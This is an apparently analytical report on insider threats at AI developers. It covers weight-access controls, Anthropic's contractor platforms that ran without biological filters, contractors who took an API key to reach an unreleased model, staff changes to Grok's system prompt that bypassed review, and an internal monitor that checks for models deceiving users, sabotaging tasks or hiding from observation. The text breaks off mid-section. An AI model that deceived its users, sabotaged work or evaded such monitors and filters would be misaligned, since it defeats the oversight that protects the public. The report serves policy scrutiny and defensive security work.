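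The August 2026 Risk Report does not appear to have changed the scope. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel techniques, and said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the standard of protecting against them. thezvi describes Anthropic's weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3". The claim about other developers is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it because companies disclose so little about their defences against their own staff.

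### Is the narrow scope reasonable?

A narrow promise can be more useful than a broad one that the company can't keep. Researchers need to work with weights, so a claim by Anthropic that it could stop any of them from stealing a model would probably be false. ai.rud.is credits Anthropic for openly placing theft by states out of scope instead of "papering over it", and Anthropic deserves the same credit for saying openly that it excludes sophisticated insiders.

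The nature of the threat also supports the exclusion to some extent. Anthropic expects a novice to need an AI model's help for weeks or months to make a biological weapon. An employee who wanted to provide that help by stealing Claude would have to get a very large file past the company's controls, and someone would then have to run the model without attracting attention. Karnofsky also pointed out that a company has its own reasons to vet people with access and keep their number fairly small.

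But these people also face the fewest obstacles to reaching the weights, and excluding them weakens Anthropic's promises about other attackers. One commenter on Habryka's post raised the case of organised cybercriminals, who typically hack an insider and use that person's access. The commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against such groups if the exception covers a large share of technical staff. Anthropic's defences against stolen passwords and hijacked laptops partly address this concern, but they do much less against a criminal group that pays a researcher to copy the weights. Because the group is in scope but the researcher is excluded, it is unclear whether Anthropic claims to be able to stop the theft.

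The 2025 reasoning also looks weaker now. Anthropic had assumed that a universal jailbreak was a more likely route to an unguarded model than theft. By February 2026, it knew of no highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak that had been available in the previous six months or more. This reflects well on its safeguards, but it makes theft relatively more important.

Anthropic's 2025 argument was also about weapons that large numbers of novices might build. Anthropic has since developed models so capable at hacking that it restricted who could use them. Offensive hacking is not one of the four threats formally rated in the Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is. A single crime syndicate might do serious damage with a stolen copy of one of these models. The small number of employees who could steal one is therefore less reassuring than it was when Anthropic wrote the exclusion.

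In the 2025 footnote, Anthropic said it was committed to improving its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. It did not set a date for bringing sophisticated insiders into scope.

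## Staff and contractor use of Anthropic's restricted models

Approval rules and transfer limits do little to stop misuse by someone who only wants a model's answers. The answers that person can get depend on which version of the model they can reach and which filters are running on it. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is. Fable 5 runs with a broader set of blocking classifiers, automated filters that stop dangerous exchanges, so Anthropic sells it generally and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation.

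Anthropic's employees use the restricted models every day. According to the August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff use Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and has not put it through its full set of pre-release tests. It held a shorter review before employees started using the model, and thezvi notes that it first deployed Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls.

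Anthropic relies on vetting for Claude Gov, a model that refuses fewer requests related to national security. In February 2026, Anthropic required the model's users to hold at least a Secret clearance and to work from accredited networks, but did not monitor what they did with it. That may be reasonable for people a government has investigated. At the time, Anthropic also had a much larger group of users without biological filters, many of whom had passed very little vetting.

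### Eleven months without biological filters

AI developers pay large numbers of people to talk to their models and judge the answers, and train the models on the results. Anthropic hires many of its raters through outside vendors. They work on what Anthropic calls human feedback platforms, which are separate from the service customers use.

Classifiers that block help with biological weapons are among the main safeguards Anthropic adopted under ASL-3. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the August report at length, says that these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access in that time and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model,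 rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

Vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors they supplied. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for people who might try to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have given them the access they needed. Red-teamers are paid to imitate attackers, so repeated questions about pathogens would not have seemed unusual.

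The cause was a software flag, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off the blocking. Traffic on the feedback platforms carried this flag too. The flag also switched off the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so the dangerous exchanges never reached a reviewer. If logging had stayed on, it might have produced many alerts within days.

Anthropic declared ASL-3 active in the same month that the gap opened. The declared control seems to have been in place for customers, but Anthropic did not know that it was missing for 50,000 other people. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so readers could not have discovered the problem from it. An outside test that started from a contractor's account might have found the gap in an afternoon.

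The failure also complicates Anthropic's reasoning that a jailbreak was a likelier route than theft to a model without safeguards, because the contractors needed neither. thezvi concludes that if someone reported getting past Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around the filters rather than found a jailbreak.

The classifiers covered the platforms again from April 2026. The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic noticed the gap, but the timing suggests a connection with the stolen API key described below, which was discovered on the same platforms that month.

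### The search for misuse

Because the usual records did not exist, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
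| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
| Contractors doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All 62 |

The staff who read these transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It noted that most conversations were short, and it thinks a novice would need sustained help.

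This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but less so about the red-teamers, because Anthropic had identified red-teaming as the job a dangerous person would want. If two of the 378 transcripts had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed both about 85% of the time. Anthropic had good reason to expect alarming questions in red-teaming work, but that expectation also makes a malicious red-teamer harder to notice.

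The largest group, 757 transcripts, came from Anthropic's own teams. Most were probably safety tests, which have to include dangerous questions. But an employee who wanted help with a pathogen would have produced a similar-looking transcript, and The Next Web does not mention anyone checking the transcripts against the employees' assigned work. Outsiders can therefore learn something from the review about misuse by contractors, but almost nothing about misuse by staff.

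Because of the episode, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

This account comes from Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but the two contractor failures appear in a different part, on chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers also relied solely on the internal version of the report, so they did not check the facts against Anthropic's records even in the section they covered.

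### Contractors with an API key

The second failure involved far fewer people and a more capable model. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic alerted it to unauthorised use of its models. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They had used the key to access models unrelated to their assigned work.

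One of these was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking biological content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

According to Anthropic, nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. ai.rud.is adds that the access ran through the vendor environment and did not touch the service customers use. The 90-minute response was quick, but it began only when the tip arrived, after the contractors had already had weeks of access. If Anthropic had monitoring on the platform that could have detected a labeller using an unreleased model, it did not catch the contractors before the tip.

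Under least privilege, the key would have worked only for the models that the labelling task needed. Obtaining it would still have been a breach, but the contractors could not have used it to reach Mythos Preview. The ten controls on weights that Anthropic listed in February would not have prevented this access even if they had all worked perfectly, because the contractors never tried to copy the weights.

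Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk of biological misuse low. thezvi agrees and would worry more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves the other model at high-risk tasks such as hacking. Reaching 10,000 in two weeks would mean collecting about 700 transcripts a day, which is easy with a script but difficult by hand. There is no evidence that the contractors tried this.

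### What the monitoring of staff use looks for

Anthropic's employees do much of their work through Claude Code, a tool in which a model edits files and runs commands. By February 2026, an automated reviewer was checking some of this activity afterward. It covered at least 10% of code edits and commands for over 90% of employees. A small minority of employees had opted out.

By August, Anthropic had extended the monitoring to most internal users, but it did not cover all employees or all use on the computing clusters with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, roughly half of agents' activity passed through the more thorough of two monitors. Software filters out common false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

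These figures might seem to show how closely Anthropic watches its staff, but the reviewer is looking for misbehaving models. thezvi reproduces the list of what the August version searches for:

- serious violations of what the user wanted, or deception of the user
- actions that weaken Anthropic's security or AI safety more broadly
- deliberate sabotage of the assigned task
- attempts by an agent to make itself or other agents harder to observe
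- anything that contributes to eight specific ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe

Two of these five compare the model's behaviour with the user's wishes. If a dishonest employee asks for something harmful and Claude does it, Claude has neither deceived its user nor sabotaged the task. The second item is more useful against dishonest employees, since one who told Claude to disable a security check might set off an alert whatever the motive. But the researchers who read the alerts specialise in AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a misaligned model can do. They would need to recognise that the employee was the problem and pass the case to someone who investigates employees.

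The February opt-out also suggests that the purpose is to learn how models behave, since a sample from most of the company is enough for that. An opt-out would make little sense in an insider-risk programme, because the people who decline to be watched are the ones a security team would most want to ask about.

So the February figures are weak evidence of checks on people, even if the percentages are high. Anthropic has separate security monitoring, and its "eyes on everything" goal would explicitly cover both insiders and models. On 31 August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker safeguards. The controls may also hinder employees who do this on purpose, but Anthropic did not say they were designed for that.

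### The directive of 12 June 2026

A US government directive dated 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

The directive restricted access by citizenship, whereas the limits Anthropic had chosen for itself followed least privilege, which grants access according to a person's job. The directive would shut out a foreign researcher whose job was to test the safeguards on Mythos 5, but not an American colleague with no need for the model. It might have hindered a foreign government that recruits its own citizens inside AI companies, but it offered no protection against an American employee who was bribed or acted alone.

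A rule like this is also hard to apply to model use, because a company has to know the citizenship of whoever is behind each request, including requests from software agents that an employee has left running. Anthropic could check personnel records for its own staff, but vendors would normally hold that information for contractors. The link between a request and a person can also break easily, as the stolen key in April showed, because a system that checks only the key cannot identify who is using it.

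By late July, the ban had either ended or gained exceptions. ai.rud.is reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 between 25 and 28 July with the model's normal safeguards removed. A ban on all foreign nationals would presumably have ruled that out. The tests do not show when Anthropic's foreign employees could use the two models again, and the heavy internal use described in August could have come from American staff alone.

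## Google DeepMind's framework and its treatment of insiders

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, doesn't appear to have published anything as specific as OpenAI's 2024 account of staff access or Anthropic's list of ten controls. Its main public document on the subject is the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Google built the policy around critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One threshold concerns models that would help people with limited resources carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

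Google has issued four versions of the framework. As of late July 2026, the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page was version 3.1, from 17 April 2026.

### Google's own levels, 2024

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, defined five levels of security for model weights, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, and level 1 limited access to raw copies of the most valuable models.

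At level 2, which Google called "lockdown of unilateral access", people outside the core research team could not have reached the weights without someone else's agreement, unless Google granted an exception for business reasons. The core researchers, who worked most closely with the weights, could still have reached them alone. At level 3, anyone with unilateral access would have had to use a hardened, tamper-resistant workstation with enhanced logging. At level 4, people would generally have had no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval.

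Google has not been as specific about its own researchers in any later version. However, the levels were options that Google might apply, and it had not yet decided which capabilities called for which level. It aimed to implement the framework by early 2025. In February, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reported that the company had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. That claim is about model testing and doesn't show whether Google had restricted anyone's access to weights.

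### The switch to RAND's scale

Google announced in the same post that it was replacing its levels. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adopted RAND's scale and recommended a level for each threshold. Version 3.0 (September 2025) kept these recommendations.

| Version | Security scale | Level for weapons and cyberattack thresholds | Level for AI research thresholds |
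|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google's own, 0 to 4 | None assigned | None assigned |
| 2.0, February 2025 | RAND's | SL2 | SL3 or SL4 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | RAND's | SL2 | SL3 or SL4 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | RAND's, plus Security Level 2+ | Security Level 2+ | SL3 or SL4 |

"Level 2" has meant two very different things in Google's framework, which makes the versions easy to misread. Google estimated in 2024 that its own level 2 was roughly equal to RAND's levels 3 to 4. From February 2025 until April 2026, its recommended minimum for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties was RAND's SL2, which is much weaker and does not include protection against a company's own staff. This wasn't necessarily a cut in security, since Google had never assigned a level to such a model before and wrote that its actual security might commonly exceed the minimum.

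Google chose SL2 because it judged that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. This is reasonable for outsiders, but an employee with access to the weights doesn't need many resources to steal them, and could pass them to someone who has no resources.

Google also adopted only RAND's goals, which describe the kind of attacker each level should withstand, and not its benchmarks, the concrete measures RAND listed for each level. Google defended this by quoting RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a complete standard. That is fair to RAND, and a security team may well find a better measure than one on a list from 2024. But without benchmarks, outsiders have little to check. If Google had adopted one that required a second person to approve access, for example, a reader could ask whether it had such a rule. Checking whether Google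 meets a goal would mean testing its defences with the skill and money of the attacker in question.

### Security Level 2+

In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google recommends a new "Security Level 2+" for models that cross its thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. The level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. According to Google, these "may include, for example":

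- dedicated insider-risk teams
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs
- red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers
- active searches for threats, with staff able to respond to incidents at any hour

Some of these would help against problems that Google largely left out of its earlier recommendations. Identity checks might catch applicants like the North Korean operatives who got IT jobs under stolen names. Reviews of training data could expose an employee trying to plant a backdoor. Google also widened the stated purpose of its security measures from preventing theft of the weights to preventing both theft and unauthorised changes.

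The weakness is the word "may", which lets Google leave out any item on the list, including the insider-risk team, and still say that it has reached Security Level 2+. Google also wrote that it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the new level and describes Google as committing to a higher standard. That description seems a little strong, because Google presents the level as the minimum that the whole field should apply, which makes it mainly a recommendation.

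Google very likely has some of these measures already, since a company of its size would be expected to have an insider-risk team. But Wang and colleagues withheld the point for insider-threat detection, and a list of measures that Google might take would probably not have earned it. Google's firmer statements in version 3.1 are more general. For instance, it wrote that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing but did not specify whether the testers ever start with an employee's access.

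Security Level 2+ ranks below RAND's SL3, even though it addresses much the same attackers, including insiders. Google doesn't use RAND's benchmarks, so the difference must come from the measures Google gives as examples. For SL3, these include additional ones "designed to prevent unilateral access".

Google therefore ties the rule against acting alone to SL3, which it recommends only for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which suggests that this recommendation did not yet apply. A Google model that could give dangerous help with biological weapons could therefore meet SL2+ even if a single researcher could copy its weights without approval. Anthropic, by contrast, reported second-person approval as part of ASL-3, which such a capability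 can trigger. Google may have the same rule for its own weights, as it does for its cloud customers' data, but the framework doesn't establish that.

Google gave the new level little publicity. It added a note about version 3.1 to an existing post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The note covers new thresholds for less extreme risks and a fuller description of risk management, but it doesn't mention insiders or Security Level 2+. Both appear in the framework's own list of changes.

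### Judging security by what other developers do

Google can continue to develop or release a model without reaching the recommended security level. Under version 3.1, it can accept the risk if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate. Google gives the example of measures at least as strong as those protecting comparable models. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

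This clause follows from Google's February 2025 argument that security is a collective-action problem. If a rival has an equally dangerous model and protects it badly, a criminal group will steal that model, and Google's extra security will slow its own researchers without making the public much safer. Google went further in version 2.0, writing that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. It removed that sentence in version 3.0 but included the comparison with other developers in its criteria for accepting risk.

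The argument is somewhat persuasive for theft by outsiders, but the clause is still troubling. Developers disclose so little about their internal security that it is hard to see how Google could make the comparison reliably, and readers can't check it. If several companies used the same clause, each could cite the others and none would have to improve. Google also didn't say who makes this judgement, and the GovAI analysis calls the framework's governance section thin.

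The argument is also much weaker for sabotage. If an employee secretly trained Gemini to favour someone's interests, Gemini's users would be harmed just as much even if a rival's training data was equally easy to tamper with. Yet Google applies the same test to security against both theft and unauthorised changes.

### Why Google sees no need for more controls on insider misuse

Version 3.1 also adds a short passage on the risks of insider misuse. Google wrote that its "baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)" effectively address these risks at its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It said that "additional mitigations beyond these established safeguards are not required" at this stage.

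Google can be satisfied with its protection against misuse and still recommend additional measures because of insiders in Security Level 2+, since the two passages cover different harms. Security Level 2+ is about people who steal or alter weights. The passage on misuse is about people who use what a model can do, such as an employee who asks an internal version of Gemini for help with a pathogen.

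Treating the two differently is defensible because misuse by an employee happens on Google's own systems, where Google could log the questions and close the account.

But that case depends on someone noticing, and Google did not list logging or monitoring of staff use among its baseline controls. It wrote that it monitors for "potential future risks related to insider misuse", which could mean watching what employees do or just keeping the issue under review. Google had been more concrete in 2024, when one of the safeguard levels in version 1.0 included some protection against inappropriate internal access to dangerous capabilities, such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal use. It dropped those levels in version 2.0.

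Misuse is also easier than theft in most respects. Far more employees can presumably query a model than can copy its weights. It isn't obvious why background checks and access restrictions would be enough against misuse if they aren't enough against theft, which fewer people could commit. Google may think that a single employee could do only limited damage, or that its internal models still refuse dangerous requests. It gave neither reason, and no evidence that the baseline controls work.

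Background checks also appear in both passages. Google counts them as an established safeguard against misuse and as a possible extra measure against theft. Perhaps everyone at Google gets a basic check and people with sensitive access would get a stricter one, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

When a model crosses a misuse threshold, version 3.1 requires Google to reduce the risk with safeguards such as monitoring and user verification before external deployment. It explicitly exempts internal deployment from this requirement. Google has a process for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but it belongs to the part of the framework on AI research and misaligned models. It may therefore not apply to an employee who uses a model to pursue a private interest in pathogens.

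Google assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before the first external deployment, although it may run some tests earlier. Employees might therefore use a model for weeks before Google knows whether it has crossed a threshold. Google defines internal deployment as release to "Google employees", which leaves unclear how the framework treats contractors who work on unreleased models.

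Google published the passage four months before Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic also had access restrictions and had thought its safeguards were working. Google may have no such gap, but its assurance would be more convincing if it disclosed how many people can use Gemini without the usual filters and whether anyone reviews what they ask.

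### The theft by Linwei Ding

At least one insider got past Google's controls before the framework existed. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He uploaded the pages from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The police arrested him in March 2024.

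During this time, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August, a judge threw out some of the convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) explains that the judge, Vince Chhabria, dismissed the espionage charges because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the guilty verdict on theft. Ding therefore no longer stands convicted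 of stealing for China's benefit, although China Money Network still called him, in effect, a convicted spy two months later.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, including the company he founded. Hess (2026) writes in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the theft was apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms, which is consistent with the judge's ruling.

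The case reflects badly on Google's controls in 2022 and 2023. Ding uploaded files for about eleven months, and nobody appears to have stopped him in the 19 months between the first upload and the download to his computer. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so a more careful insider might have taken more.

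The Ding case is much weaker evidence about the security of Gemini's weights today. Nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that Ding took weights, and Google may have protected them more strictly than documents even then. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to a few megabytes, so Ding could have taken all of them in a day under RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte a month. A one-terabyte model is more than 10,000 times as large, and moving it would be far more conspicuous. Google has also had about three years since the last upload to improve its defences, and the public trial gave it a strong reason to do so.

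Several measures in Security Level 2+ would probably not have caught Ding. He was using his own identity, so verifying it would have revealed nothing. A background check when Google hired him could not have found a company that he founded in 2023, though a later check might have. Staff available at any hour could have responded only if something had alerted them. An insider-risk team that looked for employees moving confidential files to personal accounts would have had the best chance, but Google has not disclosed whether it has such a team.

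## Disclosures by Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

In December 2025, METR found that eleven of the twelve safety frameworks published by AI developers addressed the security of model weights. The eleven included those of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. But a framework can address the subject in a few lines, and these four companies have disclosed very different amounts about their own staff.

Meta's latest framework is the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026. The latest from xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, is the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which took effect on 30 June 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2026, is unrelated to the OpenAI document of the same title. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. Meta has added some detail in two reports on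 its newest models, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

In the table, "stated in general terms" means that the company mentions a control but doesn't make clear what it involves or whether it applies to people who work with weights.

| Company | Document and date | Who may reach weights | Second-person approval | Vetting of staff | Monitoring for insider threats |
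|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Framework, April 2026; model reports, April and July 2026 | Stated in general terms | Not found | Not found | Stated in general terms |
| xAI | Framework, June 2026 | Stated in general terms | Not found | Not found | Stated in general terms |
| Microsoft | Framework, February 2026 | Stated, for high-risk models | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Amazon | Framework, February 2025 | Stated | Stated in general terms | Stated | Stated |

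None of the four companies says that a second person must approve access to weights, a control that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. Amazon comes closest, with "two-person rules for more sensitive operations", but it doesn't list the operations. Copying the weights of an unreleased model seems to qualify, though Amazon may have meant changes to its cloud network.

### Meta's looser wording on access

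Meta's first framework, from February 2025, was more specific about access than the current one. If a model reached the "high" risk threshold, Meta would limit access to a core research team. If it reached "critical", only a small number of experts would have access. In version 2, Meta replaced both limits with "protocols for heightened access controls to model weights" and did not disclose what the protocols require.

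Meta explained the change by saying that strictly limiting access to weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a broader team has to work with the model. This makes sense for critical models. In 2025 Meta planned to stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk, so hardly anyone would have needed the weights. It now allows development to continue with safeguards, which takes more people. But the reason doesn't explain the change for high-risk models, which Meta was already willing to keep developing in 2025 with access limited to the core team.

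In the new wording, Meta also promises heightened controls for critical models only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it does not attach to the less dangerous high-risk models. The framework's change log covers the new thresholds but not the removal of the small-group limits. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous".

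The first case under the new rules came in the same month. Meta concluded that Muse Spark posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, so the heightened controls should have applied to its weights. Meta reported that access to weights "is limited with read/write preventive controls and layered defenses", which presumably means that some people can read the files but not change them. It did not disclose who has read or write permission.

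Meta disclosed more about how it tracks weights. It records them in a central inventory and looks for unregistered copies, because training produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and a researcher may leave one in a folder that the security team doesn't know about. Meta gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls to those with higher scores. A central team also watches for unauthorised access, tampering and theft. This monitoring could catch an employee who opens files without permission, but Meta did not explain how it would detect one who misuses authorised access.

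Meta had promised in its framework that these reports would cover its practices against "external or internal threats". The April report doesn't discuss internal threats separately. In July, Meta wrote only that it continued to use the same approach, although it could no longer rule out that the updated model posed a high risk in cybersecurity as well.

In its tests, Meta used a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which lacks the training that makes the released model refuse dangerous requests. Meta didn't disclose who else at the company can use this version. Its framework provides for reports on the risks of internal use, but Meta plans to give summaries of them to "relevant authorities" as appropriate, so the public may never see them.

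### What changes when weights are no longer public

For years Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. Theft by an employee therefore mattered only before a model's release, and then mainly if Meta might have decided to hold the model back or add safeguards first.

Open release reduces the need to keep weights secret, so tampering was a greater danger for Meta than theft. If an employee had planted a backdoor in a Llama model, it would have spread to every company that downloaded the files, and Meta could not have recalled them. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least replace a compromised model.

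Meta has since moved towards closed models. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported in December that Meta might keep its next model closed and sell access to it. Muse Spark was at first available only through Meta's own products, and from July outside developers could use version 1.1 through an API. Meta now has to keep a closed model's weights secret after launch, for as long as the model is valuable or dangerous.

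In its April report, Meta assumed a user without access to the model's weights, so it did not test what someone could do by retraining the model for harmful purposes. That assumption is reasonable for customers but false for an employee who can copy the weights, so Meta's finding of "moderate or lower" risk after safeguards is little evidence of what such an employee could do. Meta's framework still allows it to release weights openly, and provides for retraining tests if Meta plans to do so.

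### xAI's claim about non-state attackers

In December 2025, xAI (2025) made the boldest claim of the four companies, saying its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. On RAND's scale, non-state attackers include professional crime syndicates, so this is roughly a claim to meet SL3. An employee acting alone is also a non-state actor, so the claim, taken literally, was that xAI could stop its own researchers from stealing a model, which Anthropic has said it can't promise.

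xAI gave little support for this. It listed encryption of weights, access based on a person's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. These are sensible controls, but a researcher whose role includes working with weights passes the first two by doing her job.

By June 2026 xAI had dropped the claim and instead promised to maintain a "documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its measures are designed to protect against, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. The list of attackers is longer, but the promise is weaker, because measures designed to stop an attacker can still fail. xAI didn't explain the change, which may reflect more careful drafting rather than a decline in security.

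xAI now bases its security on a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, NIST 800-171, and has SOC 2 Type II evaluations. It also says that it manages access through least privilege, roles and regular reviews. However, that statement comes in a passage about protecting "personal data and user content", so it may describe who can read customers' conversations and not who can copy Grok. The same passage mentions "personnel safeguards", which could mean background checks, training or confidentiality agreements.

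### Two changes to Grok's instructions

The framework also does not specify who may change Grok's system prompt. xAI counts system prompts among its safeguards because they instruct the model to refuse certain requests, so someone who can edit the prompt can weaken a safeguard. Employees changed Grok's prompt without proper approval at least once in 2025, and probably twice.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, and that xAI had reversed it. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. If xAI's systems had required a second person to approve each change, preventing this one would have depended much less on whether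 the employee had absorbed that culture.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said in a public statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change circumvented its existing code review process for prompts.

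By May xAI had a review process, but at least one person could get around it. xAI did not identify the person or explain the method. The person might have had permission to push changes directly to the live system, for example, in which case the fix is to remove that permission. Or a colleague might have approved the change without reading it, which calls for better reviewers. Without knowing the method, outsiders can't judge whether xAI's remedy fits the cause.

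xAI promised three things in response:

| Promise in May 2025 | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Delivered within days |
| Add checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review | None in the June 2026 framework |
| Set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours | Partial: the framework mentions real-time monitoring and alerts, but not a team |

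Publishing the prompts is an improvement because it lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions. But it helps only if the published text matches the prompt Grok is using, which readers cannot verify. An employee who can change the live prompt without review might leave the public copy unchanged.

That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI said a software update had made it follow outdated instructions for about 16 hours. The incident gives some reason to doubt the monitoring, because a team watching Grok's answers at all hours should have noticed much sooner. xAI did not blame a rogue employee, so the incident is not evidence that anyone bypassed review again.

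The promise to require review is the most important of the three for insider risk, but it has the least evidence behind it. It also leaves unclear whether Musk, who has ordered changes to Grok himself, would need anyone's approval.

### The suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in federal court in California. It alleged that he copied confidential files about Grok from his work laptop to personal storage in July, shortly before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. In early September, the judge issued a temporary restraining order that limited his work on generative AI. The order did not decide whether the allegations were true.

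If xAI's account is right, its controls did not stop Li from taking the files, and the company discovered the copying only after he had resigned. Its records supported a detailed complaint, which may deter other employees. But a court order can't erase what someone remembers from the files, and it would help little if a thief had already passed them to a foreign government.

The case makes xAI's claim about non-state attackers harder to accept without evidence, but doesn't directly contradict it. xAI made the claim in a framework dated five months after the alleged copying, and may have improved its defences in between. Like Ding's theft from Google, the case also doesn't show that an employee could have taken model weights.

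### Whether cloud security covers Microsoft's model team

Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest clouds, rely heavily on their cloud security to protect their models. Cloud security mostly involves separating customers from one another and keeping the provider's staff out of customers' data. The companies' own AI researchers pose a different problem because they need access to the weights to do their work.

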